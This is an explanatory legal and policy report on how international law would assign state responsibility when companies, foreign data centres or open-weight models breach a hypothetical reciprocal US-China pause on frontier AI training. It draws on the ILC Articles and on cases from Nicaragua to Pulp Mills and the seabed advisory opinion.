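# State responsibility for breaches of a reciprocal AI pause by companies, foreign data centres and open-weight models

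## What is a reciprocal AI pause, and why does it matter whose breach it is?

A reciprocal AI pause is an agreement between rival governments to stop training the most capable AI systems, which each side observes only as long as the other does. A state that joins the agreement is called a Party. As of early December 2026, no such pause exists. Researchers have published drafts, and the two governments whose participation would matter most, the United States and China, have begun to discuss AI risks but have not promised to slow AI development.

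A reciprocal pause works more like a ceasefire than an ordinary ban. If a state breaks a ban on some pesticide, the others can protest or impose sanctions while still observing the ban themselves. Under a reciprocal pause, each side holds back because the other does, so a single breach, or even the belief that one has occurred, can lead both to resume the race. It therefore matters a great deal whose breach it was. That is often hard to settle because private companies do most of the world's frontier training, often on machines that belong to someone else.

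Three cases cause most of the trouble:

- A company from one Party trains a forbidden model in a data centre abroad.
- A lab in a country that never joined the pause trains a frontier model.
- Someone publishes a finished model, and people everywhere gain abilities that the pause was supposed to hold back.

It is possible in all three that neither Party's government did anything at all. The side that kept its promise has still lost ground.

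### What a pause would halt

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train one by running a vast body of data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, such as additions and multiplications, each of which counts as one FLOP. A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

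Drafters of a pause favour training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), because it lets them set a numerical limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the limit would have prohibited both.

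FLOP is only a proxy for capability, which is what the drafters fear. As algorithms and data improve, a model trained at the limit a few years from now will be able to do more than one trained at the limit today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They therefore propose setting the limit low, allowing for its revision and restricting some AI research.

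Counting operations also ties a pause to physical chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the proposal uses as its reference, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, the run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy 5,000 such chips for about four weeks. A cluster of sixteen, the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, would need about four years to reach the 10^24 limit. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025.

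A developer does not have to own any of these chips. It can use rented compute, which is computing power accessed over a network on someone else's hardware, often in another country. Only data has to cross the border. The hardware's owner may not know whether the customer is training a new model or running an old one for paying users, since the same chips can do both.

A training run produces a file of weights. Its owner can keep the file on private servers and sell access to the model, or publish it so that anybody can download, run and modify the model. Models published this way, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are called open-weight models. Adapting one takes a small fraction of the computation used to train it, because whoever downloads it starts where the original run ended. A halt on new training does not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

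### Who stands behind one training run

"The company that trained it" usually refers to several organisations. In an invented example, a Chinese technology group wants to train a model using 6 × 10^24 FLOP during a pause between China and the United States.

| Actor | Part in the run | Country in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Signs the rental contract and launches the run | Singapore |
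| Parent company | Owns the developer and pays the bills | China |
| Staff | Write the code and supervise the run remotely | China |
| Data-centre operator | Houses, powers and rents out the machines | Malaysia |
| Chip owner | Leases the chips to the operator | Japan |
| Host state | Governs the territory where the chips run | Malaysia |
| Supplier state | Writes the export rules that cover the chips | United States |

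The seven actors are in five countries, only two of which have promised anything. Most people would want to blame China, but it need not appear on the contract, because the customer is a Singaporean firm. Somebody would find the link to China only by tracing the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the customer. The "home state", where the company doing the training is headquartered or incorporated, could also be either Singapore or China if the developer is registered in Singapore but has its head office in Shenzhen.

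The United States is both the Party with a grievance and the supplier state that could have refused to let the chips go to Malaysia. Washington already uses that power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the United States complained about a rented run, it could therefore be told that an American export office had let the hardware through.

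Someone who could have stopped the run did not necessarily break a promise about it. Nearly everyone in the table could have interfered. The parent could have withheld the money, the operator could have cut the power, and Malaysia could have sent inspectors.

### Three questions inside one accusation

When one Party tells another "you broke the pause", it may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

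Attribution is the legal step of treating an act as the act of a particular state. If a ministry in Beijing ordered the Malaysian run and paid for it, China itself has done what it promised not to do, through the Singaporean firm. International law has its own tests for attribution, and a company's nationality alone does not meet them.

*Did the state fail to prevent it?* Suppose instead that the technology group acted for its own profit, while regulators in Beijing saw the invoices for foreign computing power and asked no questions. The training run is then the company's act. China may still be in breach for failing to supervise the company, because a state can owe a duty to prevent, which requires it to take reasonable steps against conduct by others. A government that took every reasonable step but was deceived by a company would have met this duty, even though the model exists.

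*Does the event free the other side even if no state is at fault?* Suppose that the group forged its papers well enough to fool the Chinese, Malaysian and US governments. No state has broken a promise, but the United States still faces a Chinese company with a frontier model and may be unwilling to keep its own pause. A pause agreement can provide for this with an exit condition, an event that frees a Party even if no other Party has broken the agreement.

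The chips, the FLOP and the finished model are the same in all three versions, but what the United States may reasonably demand differs. If the government ordered the run, the United States can demand that it stop the run and account for the model. If the government was negligent, it can repair its controls, and the pause can survive while it does. If the papers were forged, there is nobody to accuse, and the sensible course may be for both sides to decide together whether the pause still makes sense.

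A government can also breach the pause without doing much to justify the other side's exit. For example, it might secretly order a training run slightly over the limit and get a useless model. That is a plain breach and a worrying sign about the government, but it gives the other side little reason to fear having fallen behind.

Merging the questions leads to two opposite errors. One is to blame a government for something it could not have stopped. The pause then collapses even though both governments wanted to keep it, and any reckless company, or any third country that wants the race to resume, can end it. The other is to excuse a government that hides behind a company. That government gets a frontier model and can deny responsibility, while the other side keeps to the pause. Guarding against one error tends to invite the other. Making each Party answer for everything its companies do anywhere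 removes the benefit of hiding behind them, but innocent governments are blamed too. If the accuser must instead prove that the government ordered the breach, innocent governments are protected, but careful cheats also escape blame because the proof is in files the accuser cannot open.

The no-fault question is the easiest of the three to leave out of an agreement, but it may well come up soon. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a joint American and Chinese halt, without enforcement elsewhere, would likely hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These are rough guesses about reaching the existing frontier, and how much longer anyone would need to reach superintelligence is a separate uncertainty. If the second estimate is roughly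 right, an outsider would catch up within a few years of the agreement's signing, without either Party being in breach. If the agreement allowed a Party to leave only in response to a breach, a Party that wanted to leave at that point would have a strong motive to find that its rival had committed one.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has agreed to stop anything, so neither can yet be in breach of a pause.

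The current talks go back to Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced after the visit that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The new dialogue held its first session in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

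Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States followed on 23–25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. Its three-sentence item establishes the dialogue, sets the next exchange for November and provides for a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly the same text, but it replaced AI with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and set the next exchange for "by" November instead of in it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. These small differences suggest how much work it would take to agree on a definition of a forbidden training run.

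The incident channel comes closest to what a pause would need, since a government that detects a suspicious run has to be able to ask the other side about it. Whether the channel could serve that purpose is an open question. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

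There has been little sign of movement towards a halt since then. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

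Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, amid new friction over American chip restrictions (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention a military understanding or a separate November session of the AI dialogue. By 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

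Brookings lists open-source models and the dialogue's relationship to chip export controls among the subjects that still need attention in the talks. A pause would have to deal with both. The two leaders could next take them up at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

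## When does international law treat a company's act as the government's own?

A government that accuses its rival of ordering a forbidden training run has to show that the run was the rival's own act. Unless the pause agreement sets its own test, general international law applies. Lawyers usually start from the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. Because the Articles are not a treaty, they bind states only where they restate customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

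Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. If a ministry trains a small model that the pause permits, the training is the state's act but does not breach the pause. A private company's training run far above the limit is not the state's act unless a rule of attribution applies.

A state that proves both elements can demand that the conduct stop and claim reparation. The Commission left the question of whether that state may also end or suspend the pause to the law of treaties.

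The starting point is that private conduct is not the state's. In theory, as the International Law Commission explains in its commentary, a state could answer for everything its nationals and companies do. International law avoids this because people and firms often act on their own account. The main exceptions are in four articles:

- Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, armed forces and courts, including those of provinces and cities.
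- Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise some public authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison. It applies only when they are using that authority.
- Article 8 covers anyone who in fact acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

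Most disputes about AI companies would depend on Article 8, which treats a company's act as the state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled the specific conduct that broke the rule. A written order to train a particular model would be enough to attribute that training to the state. Without such an order, the accuser would have to argue that the state controlled the training.

### How much control is enough?

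The case law on control comes from wars, in which governments have often worked through armed groups they could disown. The strict test dates from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States over the contras, a rebel force that the United States financed and supported. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but for the contras' acts only in certain instances where it had taken part or given directions. To hold the United States responsible for the contras' other abuses, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those abuses took place. Heavy subsidies and general control over a force that depended on American help were not enough.

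Thirteen years later, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) chose a looser test in *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*. The case was against one man, but the judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia counted as international. They held that it did if Belgrade had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. Providing money and equipment alone would not show this, but helping to plan and supervise military operations would. The prosecution did not have to link Belgrade to each operation.

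The International Court of Justice returned to the question when Bosnia sued over the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. Its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) sets out two ways to attribute the acts of a group that is not formally part of the state. If the group is completely dependent on the state and merely its instrument, it counts as an organ. Otherwise, the accuser must show that the state gave instructions or exercised effective control "in respect of each operation" in which the violations occurred. Belgrade had financed the Bosnian Serb authorities and paid some of their officers' salaries. The Court still found that they had real autonomy and that Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade ordered or controlled the killings. It therefore did not attribute the genocide to Belgrade, but it found that Belgrade had breached its separate duty to prevent it.

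The Court rejected Tadić's "overall control" test for state responsibility. According to Cassese, it reasoned that the tribunal had used the test to classify a war, which is a different issue, and that the test would make states responsible for too many acts not committed by their own organs. Cassese, who was a judge in Tadić, disagreed with the Court.

Applied to companies, the effective control test makes it easier for a government to avoid responsibility, because officials can fund a lab generously and make their wishes known without ever mentioning a particular training run. The overall control test could make a government responsible for a run it neither wanted nor knew about, simply because its officials had helped plan the lab's wider programme. For now, a state bringing a claim before the International Court of Justice should expect to have to prove effective control.

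### Why owning the company does not settle it

A government's ownership of an AI lab does not generally make the lab's training run the government's own act, because under international law a company is a legal person separate from its owner. According to Baetens (2021), the home state of a state-owned enterprise is in principle not responsible for what the enterprise does unless the "corporate veil" is lifted. Courts lift the veil, or disregard the company's separateness, when the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. They might well do so for a shell company that a ministry set up to train a forbidden model.

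Claims against Iran after its 1979 revolution show when a state is responsible for the acts of a company it owns. The International Law Commission notes that when a state-owned oil company seized a foreign firm's property, the tribunal hearing the claims did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases the tribunal did hold Iran responsible, either because the company was exercising public powers or because the state was using its control to achieve a particular result. An accuser therefore has to examine how the government used its ownership.

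Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have argued over a similar question for years. WTO rules let a country charge extra duties on imports that a foreign government has subsidised, and they treat support from a "public body" like support from the government itself. The dispute known as DS379 arose from US Commerce Department investigations of Chinese pipes, sacks and tyres. The department decided that the state-owned firms supplying Chinese manufacturers with steel, rubber and petrochemicals were public bodies, mainly because the Chinese government owned most of their shares. A WTO panel agreed, reading "public body" to mean any entity that a government controls.

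In 2011 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from such panels, reversed that reading. It held that a public body must possess or exercise governmental authority. Majority ownership does not prove that the government meaningfully controls a company, let alone that the company has such authority. The Appellate Body faulted the Commerce Department for examining little besides ownership. The ruling left open whether the suppliers were public bodies, because it found only that the United States had not gathered enough evidence about them.

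In the same ruling, the Appellate Body upheld the Commerce Department's finding that China's state-owned banks were public bodies. The Department had evidence of more than who owned the banks. Chinese law required banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies", the government appointed their chief executives, and the Communist Party had significant influence over the choice. The two groups of companies had the same majority owner, but the ruling treated them differently because the evidence about the banks was much fuller.

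In a separate opinion in the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2019), one member called the governmental-authority test a mistake that the tribunal had kept repeating. That member would have let an authority treat an entity as a public body whenever the government can control the entity or its conduct to convey financial value. The United States had argued for a similar test, based on meaningful control.

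The trade cases are only a rough guide to a pause. As the WTO Appellate Body pointed out, the WTO test depends on what kind of entity a company is, and once it is a public body, all its relevant conduct counts as the state's. Under the Articles, by contrast, attribution depends on the particular conduct. A bank could be a public body when it lends to steelmakers and still be acting for itself when it trains a trading model. In DS379, China relied on the Articles, while the United States argued that it was still an open question whether all the fine distinctions in Articles 5 to 8 had become customary law. That disagreement could resurface if the two governments signed a pause that did not address attribution, because they might not agree on the default rules.

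### From the ministry lab to the independent lab

AI developers range from government laboratories to companies that want no ties to the state. The table shows whether international law would likely treat the acts of five types of developer as the government's own.

| Developer | Main rule | When the training run is the state's |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry lab | Article 4 | Whenever staff act in their official capacity |
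| State-owned firm | Article 5 or 8 | If the firm uses public powers, or the government uses its control to bring about the run |
| Defence contractor | Article 8 | If the government orders or controls the run |
| Subsidised champion | Article 8 | Only with proof of more than money and influence |
| Independent lab | Article 11 | Only if the government later adopts the run |

A state cannot avoid responsibility by giving its laboratory a separate legal personality or by calling the model a commercial product, and a city government's laboratory is a state organ just as a ministry's is. It is harder to classify most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, which the government owns but contractors run. Whether such a laboratory is an organ depends first on American law. If it is not, the accusing state would have to rely on Article 5 or on the department's instructions to the contractor.

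Whether a developer is a state organ or a contractor matters most when it disobeys instructions. Suppose a defence ministry orders a model that stays below the pause's limit, but the team trains it past that limit. If the team works in the ministry's own lab, the excess training is still the state's act, because a state answers for its organs even when they ignore instructions. If the team works for a contractor, the ministry has a defence. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The state is still responsible if the excess was incidental to the job, but not if it clearly went beyond it. The defence also fails if the ministry had effective control of the training run, for example because its officials approved each stage.

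A contract to train a new model to the army's specification looks like an instruction to train, but a contract for access to an existing model does not, even if the army is by far the biggest customer.

A company that the state subsidises as a national champion is the hardest case, and probably a common one. In 2017 China's science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms. That designation does not make a company an organ of the state. But suppose the government also gives a champion cheap loans and reserves chips for it, and officials attend the meetings where the company plans its next models. The choice of legal test could then decide the case. Under the Nicaragua test, this counts only as support unless someone shows that officials directed the forbidden training run. Under the Tadić test, the officials' part in the planning might be enough to attribute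 the run to the state.

Regulating an independent lab does not make the lab's work an act of the state. A ministry that licenses a large training run permits it but does not instruct anyone to carry it out. Granting the licence, however, is itself an act of the state. If the pause obliges each Party to refuse such licences, granting one is a breach, whoever owns the lab.

A training run therefore becomes the state's own act when someone in government asks for it or takes charge of it. This does not follow the order of the table exactly, because a private contractor with a signed order can be legally closer to the state than a state-owned firm that trains a model to make money.

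### Does using the finished model make the run the state's?

A government that had nothing to do with a company's training run may still want the result. Article 11 lets a state take on responsibility for the run afterwards.

The classic example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, when militants occupied the building and took its staff hostage. In its 1980 judgment, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's own act, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. After the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on Washington, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The Court held that this decision turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of the Iranian state.

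The International Law Commission distinguishes adopting a company's conduct from merely supporting or endorsing it. To adopt it, the state must identify the conduct and make it its own, clearly and unequivocally. A minister who congratulates a company on a model the pause forbids has probably not adopted the training run. A state can adopt conduct through its behaviour as well as in words, and it can adopt only part of the conduct.

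If the army then starts using the model, the government has arguably adopted the company's breach, because it has knowingly benefited from it and the pause existed to keep the government from getting this capability. The argument against adoption is that the training run is over. Iran continued to hold the hostages, whereas a government that buys a finished model need not continue anything. Similarly, a government that buys ships does not adopt the shipyard's breaches of labour law. The argument against adoption seems stronger under the present rule, at least where the government simply buys access like any other customer.

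If officials seize the weights and order the company to keep training, the government has directed the further training. Article 8 then applies, whether or not the government also adopts the training as its own. If the government also announces that the whole project was a national programme, it may become responsible for the earlier training as well. A precedent is an arbitration over lighthouse concessions, in which a tribunal held Greece liable for a breach that Crete had begun before Greece acquired the island, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued it. The International Law Commission saw good reason to give adoption retroactive effect where it is unequivocal and unqualified. The state could be responsible even if the company had broken no law, since the test is whether the training violated the obligations of the state that adopted it.

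A pause agreement could avoid most of this argument by forbidding governments to acquire or use models from forbidden runs. The purchase would then be a breach in itself. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that, under existing general law, a state can incur responsibility when it develops or procures a military AI system, before anyone uses it.

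### Are Chinese companies arms of the state and American ones not?

Several of China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are private companies, but people in Washington often assume that a Chinese company's training run is the Chinese government's. They often assume that an American company's run is private. There is evidence for the assumption about China, but it concerns state-owned enterprises. *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime* (Chiang, 2018) drew on 45 American duty orders against China and described state-owned firms and banks as policy instruments, which the government directs to supply materials and loans to favoured industries.

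The Chinese government also has ways to influence private firms. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Chinese companies still sometimes defy officials. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021 although, according to press reports, China's internet regulator had urged it to wait. Within days the regulator ordered Chinese app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. Didi was plainly not a mere instrument of the state, but its punishment will have made other companies less willing to defy officials.

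American companies have resisted more openly. In 2016 Apple went to court to fight an order to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. After its employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI. Yahoo challenged a demand for users' data in a secret US court, but it lost in 2008 and complied under threat of fines of $250,000 a day.

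The US government also has legal powers over companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Like China's government, the US government also owns shares in companies, including a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that it took in August 2025.

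None of these facts would make a training run attributable to either government under Article 8. A government may have the power to compel a company without having used it to bring about a particular run, and a company that obeyed an order last year may have acted alone this year. If the pause agreement instead used the looser idea in the 2019 WTO opinion, and required only that a government be able to control a company, it would cover many developers in both countries. Because the pause is reciprocal, American negotiators who favoured such a rule for China would have to accept it for their own labs.

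The two countries still differ, largely in what outsiders can see. Apple fought its case in open court. A Chinese official can often get what they want from a company through a private conversation, and a company that refuses is less likely to get help from an independent court. Article 8 covers informal instructions as fully as written ones, but the accuser has to find evidence of them. The same rule could therefore be harder to apply to China than to the United States.

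### What a treaty could change

The two governments can agree to replace any of these default rules. Under Article 55, the Articles do not apply where a special rule of international law governs the same point. A treaty can define "the state" more broadly or narrowly for its own purposes, and a Party can also guarantee the conduct of people for whom it would not otherwise be responsible.

A treaty's wording can change which private acts a government is responsible for. The UN Convention against Torture, for example, covers torture that an official inflicts or instigates, and also torture to which an official consents or acquiesces. A pause agreement could likewise hold a government responsible for a company's training run if its officials knew of the run and let it proceed. It could instead limit responsibility to runs that a government had ordered in writing, but that would make cheating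 easier.

Drafters would have to state explicitly whether the pause's own rule on responsibility replaces the general rules. According to the International Law Commission, a special rule displaces a general one on the same subject only if there is an actual inconsistency between them or a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. If a pause agreement provided only that each Party answers for its state-owned labs, lawyers could argue over whether private contractors were outside the deal or still covered by Article 8.

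States have the same freedom with actors that the Commission did not have in mind in 2001, such as AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for AI agents that refuse to break designated treaties, recommends that states clarify, either generally or in the treaties themselves, when such an agent's acts count as those of the government that deployed it. A pause agreement may need such a clause if governments let AI agents plan and launch training runs with little human involvement.

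## What does a government owe for companies it does not direct?

A government may have breached its own duty to prevent a company's training run even when the run is not attributed to it. The dispute is then about how well the government inspected data centres and enforced its laws.

The International Court of Justice took this approach in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that states have a duty to regulate private companies that emit greenhouse gases, and that a state which neglects this duty is responsible for its own neglect. The Court was responding to some participants' argument that states are not responsible for those companies' emissions. On the Court's reasoning, if a company carried out a training run during a pause, the state's wrongful act would be its lax supervision, which the run exposed.

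### Reasonable efforts or a guaranteed result?

How much a government owes depends on what it promised. Under a duty of result, it must bring about a particular outcome and is in breach if it fails, however hard it tried. A promise that nobody on a Party's territory will train a model above 10^24 FLOP would create such a duty. Under a duty of conduct, a government must make reasonable efforts and is not in breach if those efforts fail. The duty to prevent is normally a duty of conduct.

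A treaty can combine obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A pause could require governments to ban large private training runs as an obligation of result, because passing a law is within a government's power. A promise to enforce the ban would more naturally be an obligation of conduct, because a government cannot make every company obey. The Court acknowledged in the climate opinion that some obligations have features of both, and that neither kind is automatically more demanding.

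The choice also affects when a Party can complain. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the Court held that a state breaches a duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. By the same logic, a Party that employed no inspectors might not breach a bare duty to prevent until a company trained a forbidden model. If the agreement separately required inspectors, the other side could object before any harm was done. The judgment was stricter in another respect, since a state cannot excuse its inaction by showing that its best efforts would have failed.

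General international law probably does not already oblige governments to prevent private AI training. The main cases concern physical dangers, such as naval mines and pollution, and a training run in a guarded building causes no similar physical harm. A pause agreement would therefore have to create the duty. The older cases mainly help predict how judges would interpret it.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

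On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters that sailors believed to be safe. The explosions killed 45 people and wounded 42, according to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016). Britain sued Albania and won by eleven votes to five, although the judges never established who laid the mines.

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) shows how Britain won without proving that Albania took part in laying the mines. Britain offered almost no evidence that Albania, which had no navy, had laid them itself. It argued harder that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the Court found the evidence too weak for such a grave charge. The Court accepted Britain's remaining argument, that Albania must at least have known about the minefield.

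The Court held that controlling a territory does not by itself prove that a government knows what happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But an accused government cannot simply plead ignorance, and it may have to explain what it did to find out. Because the victim state cannot investigate inside another country's borders, it may rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

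The circumstantial evidence against Albania was strong. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British ships that May. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. When the Court's experts sent a blacked-out motor vessel past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, observers at the post saw and heard it. Greece promptly appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania did not, and the Court counted this against Albania.

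Once Albania knew of the mines, it had to notify shipping and warn any vessel that approached. The Court accepted that a general notice might have been impossible if somebody had laid the mines the night before. But lookouts had reported the British ships about two hours before the first explosion, which was long enough for Albania to warn them directly.

A Party accused over a training run on its soil would be in a similar position. The run's location would not prove a breach, but the government would have to say what it had done to find out about the run. Experts might test whether an ordinary inspector with access to electricity and chip-sales records would have noticed 5,000 chips working for a month, which would be the equivalent of sending a boat past a lookout post.

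The Corfu rule's weakness is that it depends on knowledge. The Court based Albania's duty partly on every state's obligation not to allow its territory "knowingly" to be used against the rights of others. A government might therefore try to avoid responsibility by not finding out what its AI labs are doing. Later cases make this harder by requiring governments to check.

### Supervising mills and miners

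Argentina and Uruguay share a river, which they manage through a 1975 treaty and a joint commission. When Uruguay authorised two large pulp mills on its bank, Argentina sued, arguing that the treaty obliged each country to keep the river free of pollution, however careful it had been. The International Court of Justice (2010) read the obligation as a duty of diligence. Each government had to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with a certain level of vigilance, which included monitoring private operators.

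According to the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a press release on the judgment, Uruguay breached its duties to inform and negotiate because it issued permits before telling the commission about the mills and authorised construction while talks were still under way. The court found no breach of the duty to prevent pollution, because there was no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had carelessly supervised the mill that had been running since 2007 or that the mill's effluent had harmed the river. The mill stayed open, though Uruguay had to keep monitoring it.

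Argentina won on the claim that was easier to prove, that Uruguay had not consulted in time. The dates on the permits were enough to show this, whereas showing that Uruguay had been careless required a great deal of contested science. A pause agreement could therefore require each Party to notify the other before licensing any run close to the limit, since a missing notice would be much easier to prove than poor supervision. However, Argentina's only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had been in breach, which would do little to help a Party whose rival now had a frontier model.

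The seabed case is closer to the problem of private AI labs. Private companies may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors them, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the sponsor a "responsibility to ensure" that the miner follows the rules. In 2010 Nauru, a small Pacific state, prompted a request for advice on what this meant because it feared that a miner's accident could leave it with costs it could not afford. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

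The chamber held that "ensure" requires the sponsor "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", but not to guarantee the result. The sponsor must adopt laws and administrative measures, keep them in force for as long as the miner has a contract, and update them when standards change. It must also take greater care with riskier activities and act on plausible signs of danger, even if the science is incomplete.

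A private contract between the sponsor and the miner is not enough, because outsiders may be unable to read it and cannot enforce it against the sponsor. The same objection would apply to a government that tried to meet its obligations under a pause by collecting voluntary promises from its labs. Chesterman (2021) reached a similar view about AI in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, arguing that industry's self-restraint would not preserve prohibitions on the most dangerous systems and that states would have to enforce them.

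A state that sponsors a miner owes nothing for damage the miner causes, however serious, if the state took reasonably appropriate measures. If the state was careless, the claimant must still prove that the carelessness caused the damage. The chamber recognised that some damage could therefore go uncompensated, such as when a careful state sponsors a miner that cannot pay, and it suggested a trust fund for such cases. A fund would work less well for a pause, because money could make up for some of the harm to a fishery but could hardly restore a Party's position after a rival's company had overtaken it. A pause would need another remedy for harm that is no Party's fault, which is one reason to consider an exit condition.

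A clause under which each Party "shall ensure" that no company trains above the limit may look strict, but a court that followed the opinion could well read it as a promise of best efforts. Negotiators who want a guarantee should state that a Party is responsible even if it took every reasonable precaution.

### How much a capable government must do

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion gives the fullest recent account of what diligence involves. Under the opinion, a state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and it must make them work. It must also seek out scientific information about the risk and use readily available technology to reduce it. Sometimes it must notify and consult other states.

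The Court expects more of a state as its resources and capacity grow. A state that lacks the means to obtain and act on the relevant science may have an excuse for failing to take preventive measures, but limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. On this approach, the United States and China would face demanding standards, because both have large AI industries and many people who understand how training works. If either had a practical way to monitor its large chip clusters, it would need a good reason not to do so.

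The Court called the standard for preventing climate harm "stringent", partly because the evidence of serious risk was strong. A government accused of weak enforcement under a pause could object that the dangers of a given training run are much less certain. The other government could answer that both accepted the danger when they agreed on a limit, and that the seabed chamber expected sponsors to act on plausible risks without waiting for certainty. That answer seems persuasive for a run far above the limit, but a court might accept somewhat less vigilance for one slightly above it.

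### Answering directly for companies in space

Space law is much stricter. In the 1960s negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. They compromised by letting companies operate in space and making states answer for them. Under Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty*, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Article VI also requires "the appropriate State Party" to authorise and continually supervise private activities.

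On the usual reading of the Outer Space Treaty, if a private satellite operator breaks one of the treaty's rules, its state is responsible as though a government agency had broken it. The state cannot defend itself by showing that the company acted alone or that officials supervised it carefully. By contrast, a state that sponsors seabed miners is responsible only for its own failures.

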